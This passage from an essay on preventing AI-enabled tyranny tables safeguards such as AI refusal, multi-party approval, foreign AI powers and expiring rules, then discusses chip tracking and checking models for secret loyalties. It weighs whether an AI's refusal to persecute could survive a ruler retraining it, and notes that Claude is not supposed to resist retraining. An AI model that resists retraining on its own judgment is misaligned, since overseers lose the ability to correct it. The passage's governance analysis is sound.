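| AI that refuses to persecute people | Any human ruler who can't replace the AI | The ruler can retrain it, or its inherited instructions require the harm |
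| Several people who must approve changes to the AI | A secure office-seeker or an ideologue, if the others have power of their own | The ruler chooses them, or the rules allow no changes |
| Foreign powers with their own advanced AI | A ruler who wants to attack other countries | They may frighten an insecure ruler further, and often tolerate abuses inside another country |
| Rules that expire unless people renew them | Inherited instructions | A ruler can ignore them |

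Most of these safeguards have to be in place before anyone gains full control. A secure ruler has no reason to accept them later, and an ideologue may see them as a betrayal of the cause. Refusal by the AI is the main exception, because it could still protect people after every human official was gone. But it would have to survive the ruler's attempts to retrain the AI, and under its current constitution Claude is not supposed to resist retraining.

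Motives are hard to read in advance, so the most reliable measures make it harder for anyone to gain sole control. Althaus and co-authors recommend tracking advanced chips, protecting AI models from theft and checking them for secret loyalties. These measures would work equally well against people motivated by personal gain or ideology. They are less effective against someone who already runs the government or company responsible for them, so outsiders need to be able to carry out checks too.

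Temporary rules could reduce the danger from inherited instructions. Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements in 1964. Its members started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, which took effect in 1973. A project to build superintelligence could likewise begin with rules that lapse unless its members renew them. But if AI enforces those rules, it also has to enforce the expiry date, even when the people in charge would rather keep the rules.
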